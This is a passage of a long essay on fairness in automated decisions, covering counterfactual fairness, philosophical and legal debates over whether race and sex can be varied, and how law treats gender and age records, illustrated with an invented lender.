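Discrimination law rarely protects groups like these. A group of browser users would usually need to overlap with a protected group, such as older people, and Wachter says such overlap is rare. She also notes that the European Court of Justice has long resisted adding new protected grounds. She therefore wants legislatures and courts to treat artificially immutable groups as immutable for legal purposes, and to require anyone who uses them in an important decision to justify doing so.

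She would combine this with a "right to reasonable inferences". Before using a system, the lender would have to show that its data are an acceptable basis for conclusions about people, that those conclusions are relevant to lending, and that its methods are accurate and reliable. Applicants could challenge unreasonable conclusions afterwards. Interviewed in Wachter and Sutcliffe's *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* (2022), she limits the duty to decisions that could damage someone's life chances, and says it would be "mad" to ban all grouping. The lender in the example would probably have to drop its browser rule, because it could show a correlation but not much of a reason.

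Control may be the wrong test for deciding which criteria need a defence. Wachter writes that criteria should rest solely on characteristics within a person's control, though she allows exceptions. The invented lender would need exceptions for age, for missed payments that nobody can undo, and for the income of an applicant who can't work more hours. The control test also fails to protect applicants who wear a headscarf. Wachter can reply that her proposed right to reasonable inferences would protect them, because the lender would have to show that wearing one was relevant. But if every important criterion needs a justification, whether or not people control it, the concept of immutability adds little.

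Wachter has a better answer if the concept is a way into existing law. Courts already know how to treat age as a trait that needs special justification, and they might extend that treatment to mouse movements more readily than they would create a general right to sensible decisions. But discrimination law usually compares groups, and groups defined by such traits may not last long enough to compare. A lender might refuse an applicant because of their browser today and their shopping habits tomorrow. Wachter acknowledges this and argues that the harm to the person is the same, since they lose access to the loan and the ability to plan for it. That is a good reason to regulate such decisions, but consumer credit law could do so without identifying a group.

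Enforcement would be hard under either kind of law. As Wachter says in the interview, the law can help only people who know someone has wronged them. Requiring a justification in advance would reduce the problem if a regulator read it. Otherwise, much depends on what applicants can work out for themselves. The applicant who followed the lender's advice and was still refused has grounds for suspicion, but someone who applied once, with the same browser and no advice, would have no reason to think the browser mattered.

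## Whether a system may ask what would follow if a person's race or sex were different

A lender refuses a woman's loan application, and she suspects she would have got the loan if she had been a man. A similar claim about age is easy to understand, because people live through many ages. But few people have lived as both a woman and a man, and some philosophers doubt that a particular woman could have been born male. Others argue that nobody could change a person's race or sex without also changing much else about that person's life. These doubts matter because auditors rely on such comparisons when they test AI systems for bias.

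### Would it still be the same person?

In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a person could not have come from a different egg and sperm. On his view, Queen Elizabeth II might never have become queen, but she could not have been the child of other parents. If another couple had had a daughter who looked just like her, that daughter would have been somebody else.

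The sperm normally determines a child's sex, because it carries either an X or a Y chromosome. If a woman's parents had conceived a boy instead, he would have come from a different sperm, so by Kripke's reasoning he would have been a different person. But this doesn't mean that she couldn't have been male. Very high levels of male hormones in the womb can give a baby with two X chromosomes outwardly male anatomy, and some of these babies have grown up as boys. The same egg and sperm could therefore have produced someone who lived as a man.

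For race, the answer depends on what "race" means. If people could not have had different parents, they could not have had different ancestors. "If she had been white" then makes no sense if race means ancestry, but it does if race means how society classifies her, because a person whom Americans consider Black may be considered something else in Brazil.

An impossible supposition would be useless for testing a lender because, under the standard theories of counterfactuals, any statement about what would have followed from something impossible is true. If the woman could not have been a man, then "the lender would have approved her if she had been a man" and "the lender would have refused her if she had been a man" would both be true.

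David Lewis, who developed one of these theories, thought there was no single right answer about what a person could have been. He held that what might have happened to someone depends on their counterparts, people in other possible worlds who are similar enough to stand in for them. How much each kind of similarity counts depends on the conversation. Lewis thought that when philosophers insist a person could not have had a different origin, they are right in that conversation, because their insistence makes origins count. But he thought it made equally good sense to ask how things would be if a stork had brought Kripke. In a complaint about a lender, the similarities that count are those in the application, so a man with the same job, income and debts can be the woman's counterpart.

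People also have to decide how much else would have been different. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, summarise Lewis's guidance. In order of importance, a good supposition avoids large breaches of the laws of nature, matches actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible, avoids small breaches, and keeps other facts roughly similar. If we suppose that a woman had been born male, this guidance keeps history the same until about her conception and lets her schooling, job and salary differ afterwards. If we suppose only that the form had said "male" on the day she applied for a loan, her salary stays the same because it was set before that day.

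Kasirzadeh and Smart object that different ways of judging how similar an imagined situation is to the actual one can give contradictory verdicts on the same case. Specifying when the difference begins removes much of the contradiction. "If she had been born male" and "if the form had said 'male'" are different suppositions, and both can be worth examining.

An auditor can often test scoring software without settling whether a particular woman could have been a man. The software takes a list of features, so the auditor can enter her profile marked "male" and see how the software responds. Kripke's argument matters only for claims about how her own life would have gone if she had been a man.

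### What "change one thing" leaves open

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an employer that fires a man for being gay has discriminated against him because of sex. The majority applied a "but-for" test, under which something causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Court's instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

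The majority compared a man who is attracted to men with a woman who is attracted to men. The employer would have kept the woman, so the man's sex made the difference and he won. The dissenters compared him with a woman who is attracted to women. The employer would have fired her too, so in their view it fired him for his sexual orientation, not his sex.

Sexual orientation depends on a person's own sex and the sex of the people they are attracted to, so changing a gay employee's sex also changes either their orientation or the sex of the people they are attracted to. Both sides thought they were changing only sex, but that doesn't determine which of the other two to keep. One reason to favour the majority's choice is that the employer can't apply a rule against gay employees without taking each employee's sex into account.

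### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known version of this test in machine learning comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a decision about a person fair if it is the same in the actual world and in a counterfactual world where the person belongs to a different demographic group. In symbols, a model is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with features x and protected characteristic a,

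P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the characteristic could take.

Here A is the protected characteristic, X is the person's other recorded features, and Ŷ is the model's prediction. U stands for unrecorded background factors, such as talent or luck, which together with A produce the features. A←a′ means setting A to a′ in the causal model and letting the consequences follow. The left side describes the model's prediction for the person as they are, and the right side its prediction for the same person if A were different. Both sides include the person's actual features after the vertical bar because they are evidence about that person's U. The calculation follows the three steps already described for a raise in salary: working out what is specific to the person, making the change, and running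 the equations forward.

Changing a protected characteristic in a hypothetical also changes whatever depends on it, as salary did in the earlier example of imagining a female applicant as male. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, avoid estimating the changed salary by running the model on only the features that don't depend on the protected characteristic. But a real lender's software might not accept an application with the income missing.

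Removing a protected characteristic from the data can make a model less counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that can't observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. If it includes race, it can adjust for that group's preference for red cars, so that the colour indicates only aggression. In a simple linear version of the example, this makes the insurer's predictions counterfactually fair.

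Kusner and colleagues' main experiment predicts first-year grades using records of 21,790 American law students. They assume that race and sex affect earlier grades, entrance test scores and first-year grades, so they cannot use any of these scores directly. Instead, they use the scores to estimate a hidden quantity, "knowledge", which they assume is independent of race and sex, and predict from that estimate. The typical prediction error was 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a model that simply left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that included them. The loss of accuracy is small, but the claim to fairness depends entirely on the causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind such models generally cannot be falsified, even with experiments on every variable.

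### Causes that nobody can manipulate

The statistician Paul Holland would have rejected the formula when A is race or sex. Under his 1986 rule, "no causation without manipulation", something counts as a cause only if someone could, at least in principle, set it to one value or another. Nobody can assign people a race the way a doctor can give or withhold a drug.

Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, side with Holland in a study of exam questions. One of their examples is a question about basketball on the SAT, the American college entrance test, which about 27% more males than females answered correctly. They consider how a girl would have done with as much exposure to sport as boys typically have, rather than how she would have done if she had been a boy. This gives test writers something to fix, but it would miss some kinds of discrimination. If a lender's software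 deducted points from every applicant listed as female, changing a woman's experience or skills would not reveal it.

Other researchers find the rule too strict. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose causal models Kusner and colleagues use, gives the example of the moon, which causes tides although nobody can move it. In *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019) agree with an older reply to Holland that both a person's internal attributes and the things that happen to that person can be causes. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for numerous more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not.

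James Greiner and Donald Rubin kept Holland's rule but proposed, in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), measuring the effect of the race that a decision-maker perceives. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change the name on a CV, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did. The counterfactual is then about the employer reading a different CV. Nobody has to imagine the applicant as a different person, so Kripke's problem doesn't arise.

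But it is hard to change one part of a perception without changing others. An employer who reads a name as Black may then read the same school and address differently. Mossé and colleagues conclude that the same problem arises again when race is replaced with perceived race.

In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggest treating race as a combination of many elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which an experimenter can vary. Such an experiment shows the effect of the varied element clearly but may reveal little about the rest. If a lender ignored names but marked people down for their postcodes, a test that varied only names would miss the postcode effect. If software makes the decisions, an auditor can easily test many elements by changing one input at a time or, for a language model, by sending two prompts that differ only in a name.

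### If race is made of other things

Several legal scholars and philosophers think this whole approach misunderstands race and sex. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made the case about race in 2019, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, extended it to sex and to causal models. For race, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. On the usual account, a decision discriminates by race only if the person's race caused the worse treatment.
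2. A causal model can test this only if someone can change race in the model while its other mechanisms stay as they are. (This requirement is called modularity.)
3. Names, schools and neighbourhoods partly constitute race. In other words, they are part of what it is to be Black or white in a particular society, and not separate effects of it.
4. Nobody can change a thing while leaving everything that constitutes it as it was.
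5. So nobody can change race alone in a model that also contains names, schools and neighbourhoods.
6. So such a model can't show whether a decision discriminates by race.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on the difference between causing something and constituting it. In the northern hemisphere, being in August is part of what it is to be in summer, not a cause of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. Suppose a modeller treats attending Sunday Mass as an effect of being Catholic, then imagines that all Catholics go to a synagogue on Saturday instead. Modularity implies that everything else about being Catholic would stay the same. But the change would alter what "Catholic" means, so the modeller couldn't assume that being Catholic would still have its old effects.

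Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women, but the gap disappeared within departments, because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. Pearl separates sex from choice of department and counts only the direct effect of sex on admission as discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that a society's view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means in that society, so an analysis that sets this view aside leaves out much of what made the gap worrying.

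*What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us about Sex and Causes* (2020), by Robin Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Elise Sugarman, objects that the majority and the dissent in *Bostock* both treated sex as a bodily trait that a court can vary while holding everything else fixed. If the expectation that men will be attracted to women is part of being a man in a given society, an employer that fires a man for defying it has punished him as a man, and a court could reach this conclusion without imagining him as a woman.

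Step 3 is open to dispute because some philosophers who regard race as a social invention think it consists only of ancestry and appearance, with schools and neighbourhoods among its effects. Step 4 also applies less clearly to one person than to a whole category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic can skip Mass and remain Catholic. Similarly, a Black applicant from a mostly white neighbourhood is unusual but possible, and an auditor who enters that profile hasn't changed what being Black means. The lender's response therefore shows how it treats such an applicant. The objection is stronger against calling this result "the effect of race", especially when the auditor changed only a name and found no difference.

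Kasirzadeh and Smart bring the objection to machine learning. They warn that designers who make race a column in a table and vary it have already taken a position on what race is. They argue that counterfactual fairness may fit only the theory that race is a biological trait, which they call scientifically outdated. This conclusion is too strong. Part of their argument is that counterfactual fairness keeps everything else about the person the same, but Kusner and colleagues' definition lets whatever depends on race change. A model can also treat a social classification as a cause of how people fare without implying that it is biological.

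Their practical advice is sounder. Before using a claim such as "if Nora had not been Latina, the lender would have approved her", designers should state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, what they are holding fixed and why, and what harm the choice might do. A lender that never considers these questions still makes assumptions about race, because its software has to keep some features the same and let others change.

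### Race as a summary of other facts

Mossé and colleagues accept that nobody can change race without changing what constitutes it, but deny that this rules out a causal model. They compare race to colour. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, the red colour causes the pecking, although nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. The two descriptions create a problem only if a modeller treats "red" and "crimson" as separate causes in one model.

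Their solution uses two models, a detailed one that contains shades and a simpler one that contains colours. A mapping between them, which they call an alignment, specifies which shades count as red. In the same way, a detailed model can contain a person's name, ancestry, education and neighbourhood, and a simpler model can contain race. Race then causes an outcome if the outcome changes when we change the detailed facts in a way that changes the person's race.

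This works only if the models predict the same effects. Turning crimson to cyan and turning scarlet to turquoise are both ways of turning red to blue, so both must stop the bird from pecking. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency and allow it to hold approximately. The condition is hard for race to meet. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV and changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, would both tend to change the race an employer associates with the CV, but they might affect the chance of an interview quite differently. Mossé and colleagues say it is an open question whether race meets the condition across many situations. They therefore show that race can be a cause even if other things constitute it, but not that it is a cause in any particular lender's decisions.

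The method also doesn't determine which comparison matters. Suppose researchers send a man and a woman with matching CVs to job interviews, both in skirts and makeup. Only the man is defying expectations about how people of his sex dress. The pair is therefore a good test of whether employers treat such men as well as they treat women who dress conventionally, but a poor one of whether they treat typical men and typical women alike. Mossé and colleagues think researchers have to choose the comparison by considering which people ought to be treated similarly, and should openly state that moral judgement.

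They also distinguish two counterfactuals that a claim using a word like "race" or "child" could refer to. In an example from Dembroff and co-authors, a girl called Oona may not watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". This could mean that she would be allowed to watch it if she were an adult, or if she were still a child but society had different rules for children. Likewise, a person who says that a woman lost a job because of her sex might mean that the employer would have hired a man, or that it would have hired her in a society with different expectations of women. Scoring software can't easily test the second claim, because its training data come from a society with the existing expectations.

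### Letting other traits vary with race

The critics and many of the experimenters agree that measuring an effect of race means holding everything else equal. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects this assumption. Leavitt starts from a single decision-maker who could meet either of two people. If y(1, v) is the response to a person of one race with other traits v, and y(0, v′) is the response to a person of another race with other traits v′, then an effect of race is

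y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

In this formula, v and v′ can differ. The all-else-equal effect sets v = v′ and averages over one set of traits that both groups share. The within-race effect averages each group over the traits typical of that group. Mixed effects hold some traits equal and let others take the values typical of each group.

Suppose a prosecutor is deciding from an arrest file whether to bring charges. An all-else-equal comparison might place both a Black and a white suspect in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn. A within-race comparison might place the Black suspect there and the white suspect on the wealthy Upper East Side of Manhattan. In Leavitt's view, actual or presumed ancestry determines a person's race, so a suspect of either race could live in either neighbourhood. Leavitt thus answers the constructivist objection by denying that an unusual combination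 of traits is meaningless.

Leavitt argues that reliable results require chance to decide which prosecutor reads which file. If harsher prosecutors got more of the Black suspects' files, the results would mix up differences between prosecutors with the effect of the suspects' race. Researchers often defend the all-else-equal design as the only reliable one, but race and neighbourhood can go together in the files without causing that problem. As long as every relevant combination appears in some files, the same experiment can measure any of the effects.

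Leavitt tests this on a 2024 experiment by Zárate and colleagues, in which a national sample of Hispanic adults rated a fictional politician after hearing a recorded speech. The politician was either Josh Martin, whom the introduction called white, or Josué Martínez, whom it called Latino. The speech was in English, or it included two sentences of Spanish in either an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded all the speeches. For the weights, Leavitt used Spanish-language advertisements by real candidates for the U.S. House of Representatives between 2010 and 2018. ("Anglo" here means white and not Hispanic.)

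| | Spanish in an American accent | Spanish in a native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Anglo politician, from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of the Hispanic politician | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |

Within each column the ratings barely differ, so the all-else-equal effect is indistinguishable from zero, at −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03). The within-race effect mostly compares a Hispanic politician with a native accent (rated 0.62) to an Anglo politician with an American accent (rated 0.49). This effect is clearly positive, at 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.15).

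Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do reward Hispanic candidates, provided the candidates speak as most Hispanic candidates do when they campaign in Spanish. The table also supports the simpler reading that listeners liked the native accent, since they liked it just as much when it came from the Anglo politician. This is a preference for Hispanic candidates if the accent is part of being Hispanic, but a preference for good Spanish if an accent is a separate trait that anyone might have. The data can't settle which view is right, because both are consistent with every number in the table.

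Both estimates leave out the speeches entirely in English. Listeners to those speeches did prefer a politician they perceived as Hispanic, by 0.14, even though the recording was the same. So the experiment doesn't show that race matters only through language. That effect may not be due to race alone, because people in a separate survey rated the name "Josué" as more foreign and more working-class than names typical of white people.

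Mixed effects are probably the most useful for lending. Leavitt gives the example of American research on health care, where a standard definition of unequal care excludes differences due to patients' needs and preferences. Researchers therefore hold health equal between racial groups but let income differ, because being poor is not a good reason for worse treatment. An auditor of the invented lender might hold missed payments equal, since they are relevant to repayment, and let features such as accent or postcode vary with the group. In choosing what to hold equal, the auditor is judging which features a lender may fairly count.

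### A lender that considers only income

These answers can be far apart. Suppose another lender approves everyone who earns more than 40,000 and ignores everything else. In group A, 70% of applicants earn more than that, and in group B, 40% do.

| Comparison | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the group label and keep each person's income | No difference | Does the lender treat people with the same income differently because of their group? |
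| Let income follow each group's own pattern | A gap of 30 percentage points | How much more often does the lender approve people from group A, given what each group earns? |
| Suppose one person had been born into the other group | Depends on the causal model | Would this applicant have got the loan? |

Swapping labels changes nothing because the lender never looks at them. This rules out one kind of discrimination, but swapping labels would also change nothing if the lender had chosen 40,000 precisely because few people in group B earn it. The gap of 30 points is Leavitt's within-race effect, and since the lender applies one rule to everyone, it equals the ordinary difference in approval rates. It shows how the rule distributes loans, but not that the lender meant to exclude anyone or that income is a bad reason to refuse a loan.

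By the standard of Mossé and colleagues, "income above 40,000" exactly describes what causes this lender's decisions. Group membership is not a good description if income is part of what constitutes the group, because changes from group B to group A then have different effects. Some would raise a person's income past 40,000 and others would not.

The gap also doesn't show that belonging to group B lowered anyone's income. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) divide such differences into three parts. A direct effect arises when the decision depends on the group itself, and here it is zero. An indirect effect comes through something the group affects, such as income. A spurious effect comes from a shared cause, such as a birthplace that influences both a person's group and their income. The 30 points could be indirect,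 spurious or both.

Suppose they are entirely indirect, and the invented applicant, who earns 32,000, belongs to group B and applies to this lender. If membership costs everyone in the group 9,000 a year, the applicant would have earned 41,000 in group A and got the loan. But perhaps membership costs some people much more and others nothing, and the applicant is among the latter. Both accounts can fit the same income records. The approval rates alone imply only that between 30% and 60% of group B would have gone from refusal to approval. At the top of that range, another 30% would have lost a loan they now have. Rho and colleagues develop a general method for calculating such ranges, because in many practical cases the data do not determine a single answer.

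If the gap is entirely indirect, counterfactual fairness requires the lender to give each person in group B the decision they would have got in group A, so the two groups' approval rates must match. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that this holds generally and that counterfactual fairness is therefore little more than demographic parity, the older requirement of equal rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

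Equal rates are not enough by themselves. A lender could approve the better-paid half of group A and the worse-paid half of group B. The rates would match, but every decision would be reversed if people changed group and kept their place in the income ranking. Rosenblatt's proposal that a fair method should preserve the order of people within each group would exclude this lender.

The lender could meet that requirement by approving the best-paid 55% of each group. It would then need a lower income threshold for group B than for group A, so it would have to use the group label. Someone in group B who earned just enough would lose the loan if an auditor swapped the label and kept their income the same. As long as the groups' incomes differ in this way and the lender approves people by income, it can't both approve the two groups at the same rate and pass the label-swapping test.

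## Gender, age, disability and nationality as test cases

An auditor can swap "female" for "male" in a loan application, but the result means little unless the auditor knows what the entry records. It might describe the applicant's body, the way they live or what a government has certified. A designer labeling a trait also has to know what the record refers to before deciding whether the trait can change, in which direction, and whose act would change it.

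### What a gender column can record

A column headed "gender" can refer to a person's body, their identity, their legal status or just an earlier database entry. Chromosomes stay the same for life, but hormones and surgery can alter other sexual characteristics. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or neither. It may last a lifetime or shift, but people don't seem able to choose it. A court or an official can change legal status, and anyone with editing rights can change a database entry, which may have been wrong from the start.

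England's cervical screening programme automatically invites people whose doctors have registered them as female. A transgender man registered as male gets no invitation, though he may still have a cervix. If he were registered as female, he would be invited, but the letters would address him as a woman. Recording sex and gender separately would let the health service invite him and address him correctly.

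### Sex as a fact about conception or birth

President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (2025), requires U.S. federal agencies to use "sex" for a person's "immutable biological classification as either male or female". It defines a female as someone who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and a male as someone who belongs to the sex that produces the small one. The order requires passports, visas and federal personnel records to give sex in this sense, and it bars agency forms from asking about gender identity.

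Like Tennessee's definition by anatomy and genetics at birth, this one describes a past fact, which can't change. But nobody examines an embryo at conception, and an embryo produces no reproductive cells. Officials have to infer the classification from later evidence, usually a birth certificate, which can be misleading. Some children with XY chromosomes and internal testes look female at birth, and their doctors find the testes only at puberty. If the order's definition makes such a child male, the entry "female" was always wrong and should be corrected. Even an agency that fully accepts the order therefore has to keep the column editable.

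In November 2025, in *Trump v. Orr*, the U.S. Supreme Court let the government require passports to show the holder's sex at birth while a lawsuit against the rule continued. The Court compared this to printing the holder's country of birth, because both entries attest to a historical fact. That is a fair description of the new entry, but border officers also use passports to check that the holder is the person described. Unlike a birthplace, the sex entry can seem to conflict with the holder's appearance, and an officer may question a bearded man whose passport says "F".

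British law also has a definition tied to birth, but a narrower one. The UK Supreme Court's *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025) concerned a Scottish law that set targets for the number of women on public boards. The ministers' guidance counted transgender women who held a gender recognition certificate. Under a 2004 statute, this certificate changes a person's gender "for all purposes", unless other legislation makes an exception. The five justices unanimously held that the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main discrimination statute, is such an exception, and that "sex" in that Act means biological sex. Doughty Street Chambers' *Supreme Court rules on the definition of 'sex' under the Equality Act* (2025) reports that the court explained this as a person's sex at birth.

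The justices reasoned mostly from what would make the Act workable. Its pregnancy provisions protect women, so they would make no sense for a pregnant transgender man if his certificate made him a man under the Act. The justices also noted that certificates are private, so an organisation that had to treat certificate holders differently from other transgender people would have no way to tell who had one, since it couldn't ask. This is a good argument against making duties depend on a document nobody may inspect, but a weaker one for using sex at birth, which a shop or gym often can't check either.

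The ruling doesn't make sex immutable throughout British law. Gender recognition certificates remain valid, so a transgender woman who has one can be legally female for some purposes and male under the Equality Act. A column headed "legal sex" therefore has no single correct value for her. Transgender people also keep the Act's separate protection against discrimination because of gender reassignment. A transgender woman, with or without a certificate, can still claim sex discrimination if someone treats her worse because they perceive her as a woman.

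### Gender as data that can be wrong

The Court of Justice of the European Union has applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to gender records. The regulation allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need and requires them to keep it accurate. The court first considered whether a company should have the data at all. SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets, made online customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" so that it could personalise its messages, and an association called Mousse objected. As the court explained in *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a railway doesn't need a title to carry a passenger, and it could use greetings that suit everybody. ILGA-Europe's *French court orders end to mandatory gender titles on train tickets* reports that France's highest administrative court applied the ruling in July 2025.

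Designers can avoid every question about whether a feature is mutable by not collecting it. But without a record of gender, nobody can compare how a company treats men and women, a problem that auditors of American lenders have met. *Mousse* was about greetings, so it leaves open whether a lender could justify collecting gender for an audit.

Two months later the court ruled on gender data that an authority already holds. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) describes the case, known as *Deldits*. VP, an Iranian, had obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 because of their transgender identity. Their medical certificates stated that they were born female and that their gender identity was male. The asylum authority granted protection based on the certificates but registered VP as female. When VP asked for a correction in 2022, the authority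 refused because VP had not proved they had had surgery.

The court's reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. People have a right to the correction of inaccurate data about them.
2. Whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which an authority collected them.
3. If the purpose was to identify VP, the entry would appear to refer to the gender VP lives in, not the one assigned at birth.
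4. So if the Hungarian court finds that this was the purpose and that the entry is wrong, the authority must correct it.

The authority may ask for evidence, such as a medical certificate, but never for proof of surgery. In the passages that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency reproduces in FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), the court says that demanding such proof undermines the essence of the rights to bodily integrity and private life. It also rejects the excuse that Hungary has no procedure for recognising a change of gender. (Hungarian law has not allowed one since May 2020, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee.)

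The second step matters most for database designers because it makes accuracy depend on the purpose of the data. For the same person, "female" could be inaccurate in a register used for identification but accurate in a birth record. The ruling is therefore compatible with a biological definition of sex, but under it that definition doesn't determine what every register should contain.

A third case concerned a Bulgarian woman, registered as male at birth, who lives in Italy. Bulgarian courts had refused to amend her records because the country's highest civil judges read "sex" as purely biological. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member State legislation which does not permit the amendment of the gender* (2026) sets out the ruling, known as *Shipov* or *Shipova*, that a member state must let citizens who have moved within the Union amend their gender data. The court reasoned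 that an identity card that doesn't match how someone lives hinders free movement, because the holder may have to dispel doubts about who they are at identity checks, at borders and at work. Because this reasoning depends on free movement, it gives less help to Bulgarians who have never left the country.

In July 2026 the Bulgarian Supreme Court ruled for her and three other applicants. TGEU's *Bulgaria's Supreme Court opens the door to legal gender recognition*, a joint statement by campaign groups, welcomes the decisions but criticises the judges for keeping a requirement of hormone treatment. They kept it despite saying that nobody may demand proof of medical or surgical intervention. The requirement makes legal recognition depend on a change to the body, which is hard to reconcile with the judges' own view that people have a right to determine their gender identity.

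### The Hungarian refusal

Hungary's highest court, the Kúria, has declined to extend *Deldits* to the national register of personal data and addresses. *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register* (Szabó, 2026) is the first public account of the decision, written by a lawyer who advised the claimant's side. A woman listed as "male" in the register asked for a correction. The Kúria refused, reasoning that the register copies its "sex" entry from the birth register, which records sex at birth, so the entry never described her lived gender and a change in how she lives can't make it inaccurate. The court considered the asylum register in *Deldits* different because it didn't merely copy another register.

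The Kúria is right that a record of a past fact, such as an applicant's income on the day they applied, stays accurate when circumstances change. The main question is whether the disputed column is such a record. Szabó argues that it isn't, because its heading is "sex", not "sex at birth", and officials use the register to identify people in their present dealings with the state. On his view, an entry that makes a woman harder to identify defeats the register's purpose, whatever its origin.

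Szabó has the better reading of *Deldits*, under which what matters is the purpose of the data, not where an authority copied them from. If copying were a defence, a government could escape the ruling by filling all its registers from the birth register. The Kúria did have some discretion, because the European court let national judges establish a register's purpose. But it also objected that a court can't create a new category of data without legislation. Szabó answers that the birth register can keep sex at birth while the identification register holds current gender, in an extra field if necessary. He wrote that the claimant's side would go next to Hungary's Constitutional Court.

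The hypothetical lender could easily repeat the Kúria's mistake. Suppose its software matches applicants with their past accounts by name, date of birth and gender, and a designer labels gender immutable so that the software never advises anyone to change it. The software may then fail to match an applicant who has corrected their gender entry, and treat them as having no credit history. The designer should have told the advice tool never to recommend a change of gender, and separately told the matching tool to accept a change that the record keeper has made at the person's request.

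### An attempt to become younger

A person's age increases every year without anyone's action, and no treatment or decision can reduce the time since their birth. The recorded number, however, depends on the counting method. South Koreans traditionally counted themselves as one year old at birth and added a year each January. When the country standardised on the international method for official purposes in June 2023, many people became a year or two younger by official count, although their dates of birth stayed the same.

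In 2018 Emile Ratelband, a 69-year-old Dutch motivational speaker, asked a court in Arnhem to move his date of birth from 11 March 1949 to 11 March 1969. He said he felt twenty years younger and that his age put off employers and people on dating apps. He argued that since people could change their name and gender, they should be able to change their age. The court refused. It said he was free to feel and act twenty years younger, but that the law attaches rights and duties to age, such as voting and attending school, and that the change would erase twenty years of events from the public registers.

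The philosopher Joona Räsänen defended legal age change in *Moral Case for Legal Age Change* (2019), but only for people who meet three conditions. The person must genuinely feel that their age differs significantly from the number of years they have lived. Their biological age, meaning the condition of their body compared with other people's, must also differ significantly from that number. Finally, the change must be likely to prevent or reduce discrimination against them.

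The second condition helps prevent people from changing their legal age on a whim, but it is hard to apply. Scientists estimate biological age from blood tests, physical performance or chemical marks on DNA, and these methods can disagree about the same person, so a state would have to choose one. The third condition raises a question similar to whether a job seeker with a Black-sounding name should use a different one. A new legal age might help one person get past a biased employer, but the employer would keep rejecting everyone else of the same age. Räsänen's proposal could still help someone who needs a job now and can't wait for employers to become less biased.

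Ratelband's comparison of age with gender fails under the *Deldits* test. A register holds dates of birth partly to establish when rights and duties begin, and how old someone feels is irrelevant to that. Gender in an identification register has a different function, because other people can compare the entry with how the person lives. A state could perhaps meet the Dutch court's worry about lost records by keeping the date of birth and recording a separate legal age. It would then have to decide, for each law, which age counted.

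The invented lender's formula gives 2.07 points to a 69-year-old and 1.47 to a 49-year-old, so Ratelband would have lost 0.60 points if the court had granted his wish to lower his legal age.

### How American lenders may score age

Regulation B is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule for carrying out the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* still allows age in a credit score if the scoring system is "demonstrably and statistically sound", meaning that the lender built it from data about borrowers and rechecks it periodically. The regulation defines age as the number of fully elapsed years since birth, which excludes felt and biological age.

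To avoid counting age against applicants aged 62 or over, a scoring system must give them at least as many points for it as it gives the most favoured younger group. Suppose the invented lender found that borrowers repay best at 50 and took off 0.03 points for each year after that. A 50-year-old would get 1.50 points for age and a 61-year-old 1.17. At 62 the rule would require at least 1.50 again. A 61-year-old who was 0.30 points short would qualify on their next birthday, while a 55-year-old who was also 0.30 points short would get further from approval each year until 62. An adviser can't use a label recording that age only rises to work out whether waiting will help.

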